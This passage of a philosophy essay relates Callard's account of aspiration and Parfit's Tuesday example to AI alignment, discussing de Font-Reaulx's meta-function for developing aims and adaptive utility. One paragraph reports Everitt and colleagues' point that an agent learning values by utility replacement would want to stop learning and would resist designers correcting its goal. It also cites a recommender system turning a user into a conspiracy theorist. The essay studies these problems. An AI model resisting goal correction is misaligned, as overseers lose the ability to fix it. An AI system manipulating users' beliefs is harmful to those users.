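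Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he leaves open whether full rationality requires more. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. This man might schedule an agonizing operation for a Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. He could plan this very well, and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense, even if his preferences are in some way irrational.

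The woman who wants only quiet evenings may have a similar fault. She has made no mistake about means, but she gives no weight to anything except quiet, including the love she would have for her child. If there are reasons to care about such things, a fully rational agent would respond to those reasons and might change its ends. Callard and Millgram think that people can learn what is worth caring about, while Hume would say that the woman simply has an unusual passion. The theorem doesn't settle that disagreement, because Everitt and colleagues take the agent's first utility function as given.

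### Agents whose aims develop

Some people interested in AI safety have suggested that Callard's work could help an AI system judge whether a more intelligent successor, which it might design or become, would act well. The system cannot predict the successor's decisions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. Jane is in a similar position, since she cannot foresee how she will hear Schubert after a year of listening. The proposal is to study how aspirants move toward a point of view they do not yet understand, and then to find a mathematical version of that process that a machine could use.

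I can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat me, even though I cannot predict her moves, because I know that she is trying to win. An AI system could trust a wiser successor for the same reason if it knew that they shared a goal. Jane does not have this assurance, because she has yet to learn what she will be trying to get out of music. Her case is closer to another problem in AI safety, how a system could learn what to value.

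In *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, de Font-Reaulx argues that there is a substantial probability that the aims of human-level AI systems would change fundamentally during their lifetimes. In that case, choosing the right aims at the start would not be enough to make the systems safe. Designers would need to create a "meta-function", a rule that guides the changing aims toward an equilibrium in which the system behaves in accordance with human values.

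For example, such a rule might move the value Jane places on music halfway, each month, from its present level toward how rewarding she finds it when she listens attentively. If she starts at 0 and finds it rewarding to degree 8, her value rises to 4, then 6, then 7, and settles near 8. The rule stays the same throughout, but it describes how Jane's goals change and is not itself a goal she pursues. Mill's account of association similarly describes how a man comes to love money.

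An agent that can control its own development may not leave such a rule in place. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent that learns its values by having its utility function replaced over time will want to stop learning. It would also resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its goal. In September, a realistic Jane who cared only about her marks would switch off the rule if loving music was going to distract her from her other subjects.

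One way round this is to give the agent a fixed goal that it has to learn about, as in adaptive utility. Learning then serves its present goal, so it has no reason to stop learning. The alternative is an agent that does not judge every change by its present aims. It could let its aims develop, but it would need some other protection against bad influences, because a harmful change can also end in an equilibrium. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he may be settled in his new views.

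De Font-Reaulx's requirement that the equilibrium fit human values would rule out Bob's case, but designers would have to know a lot about those values to apply it. Jane's teacher can guide her because he already loves music and can hear when she is missing something. The designers of a meta-function, however, would be trying to guide a system toward values that they may only partly understand and that may still be changing.
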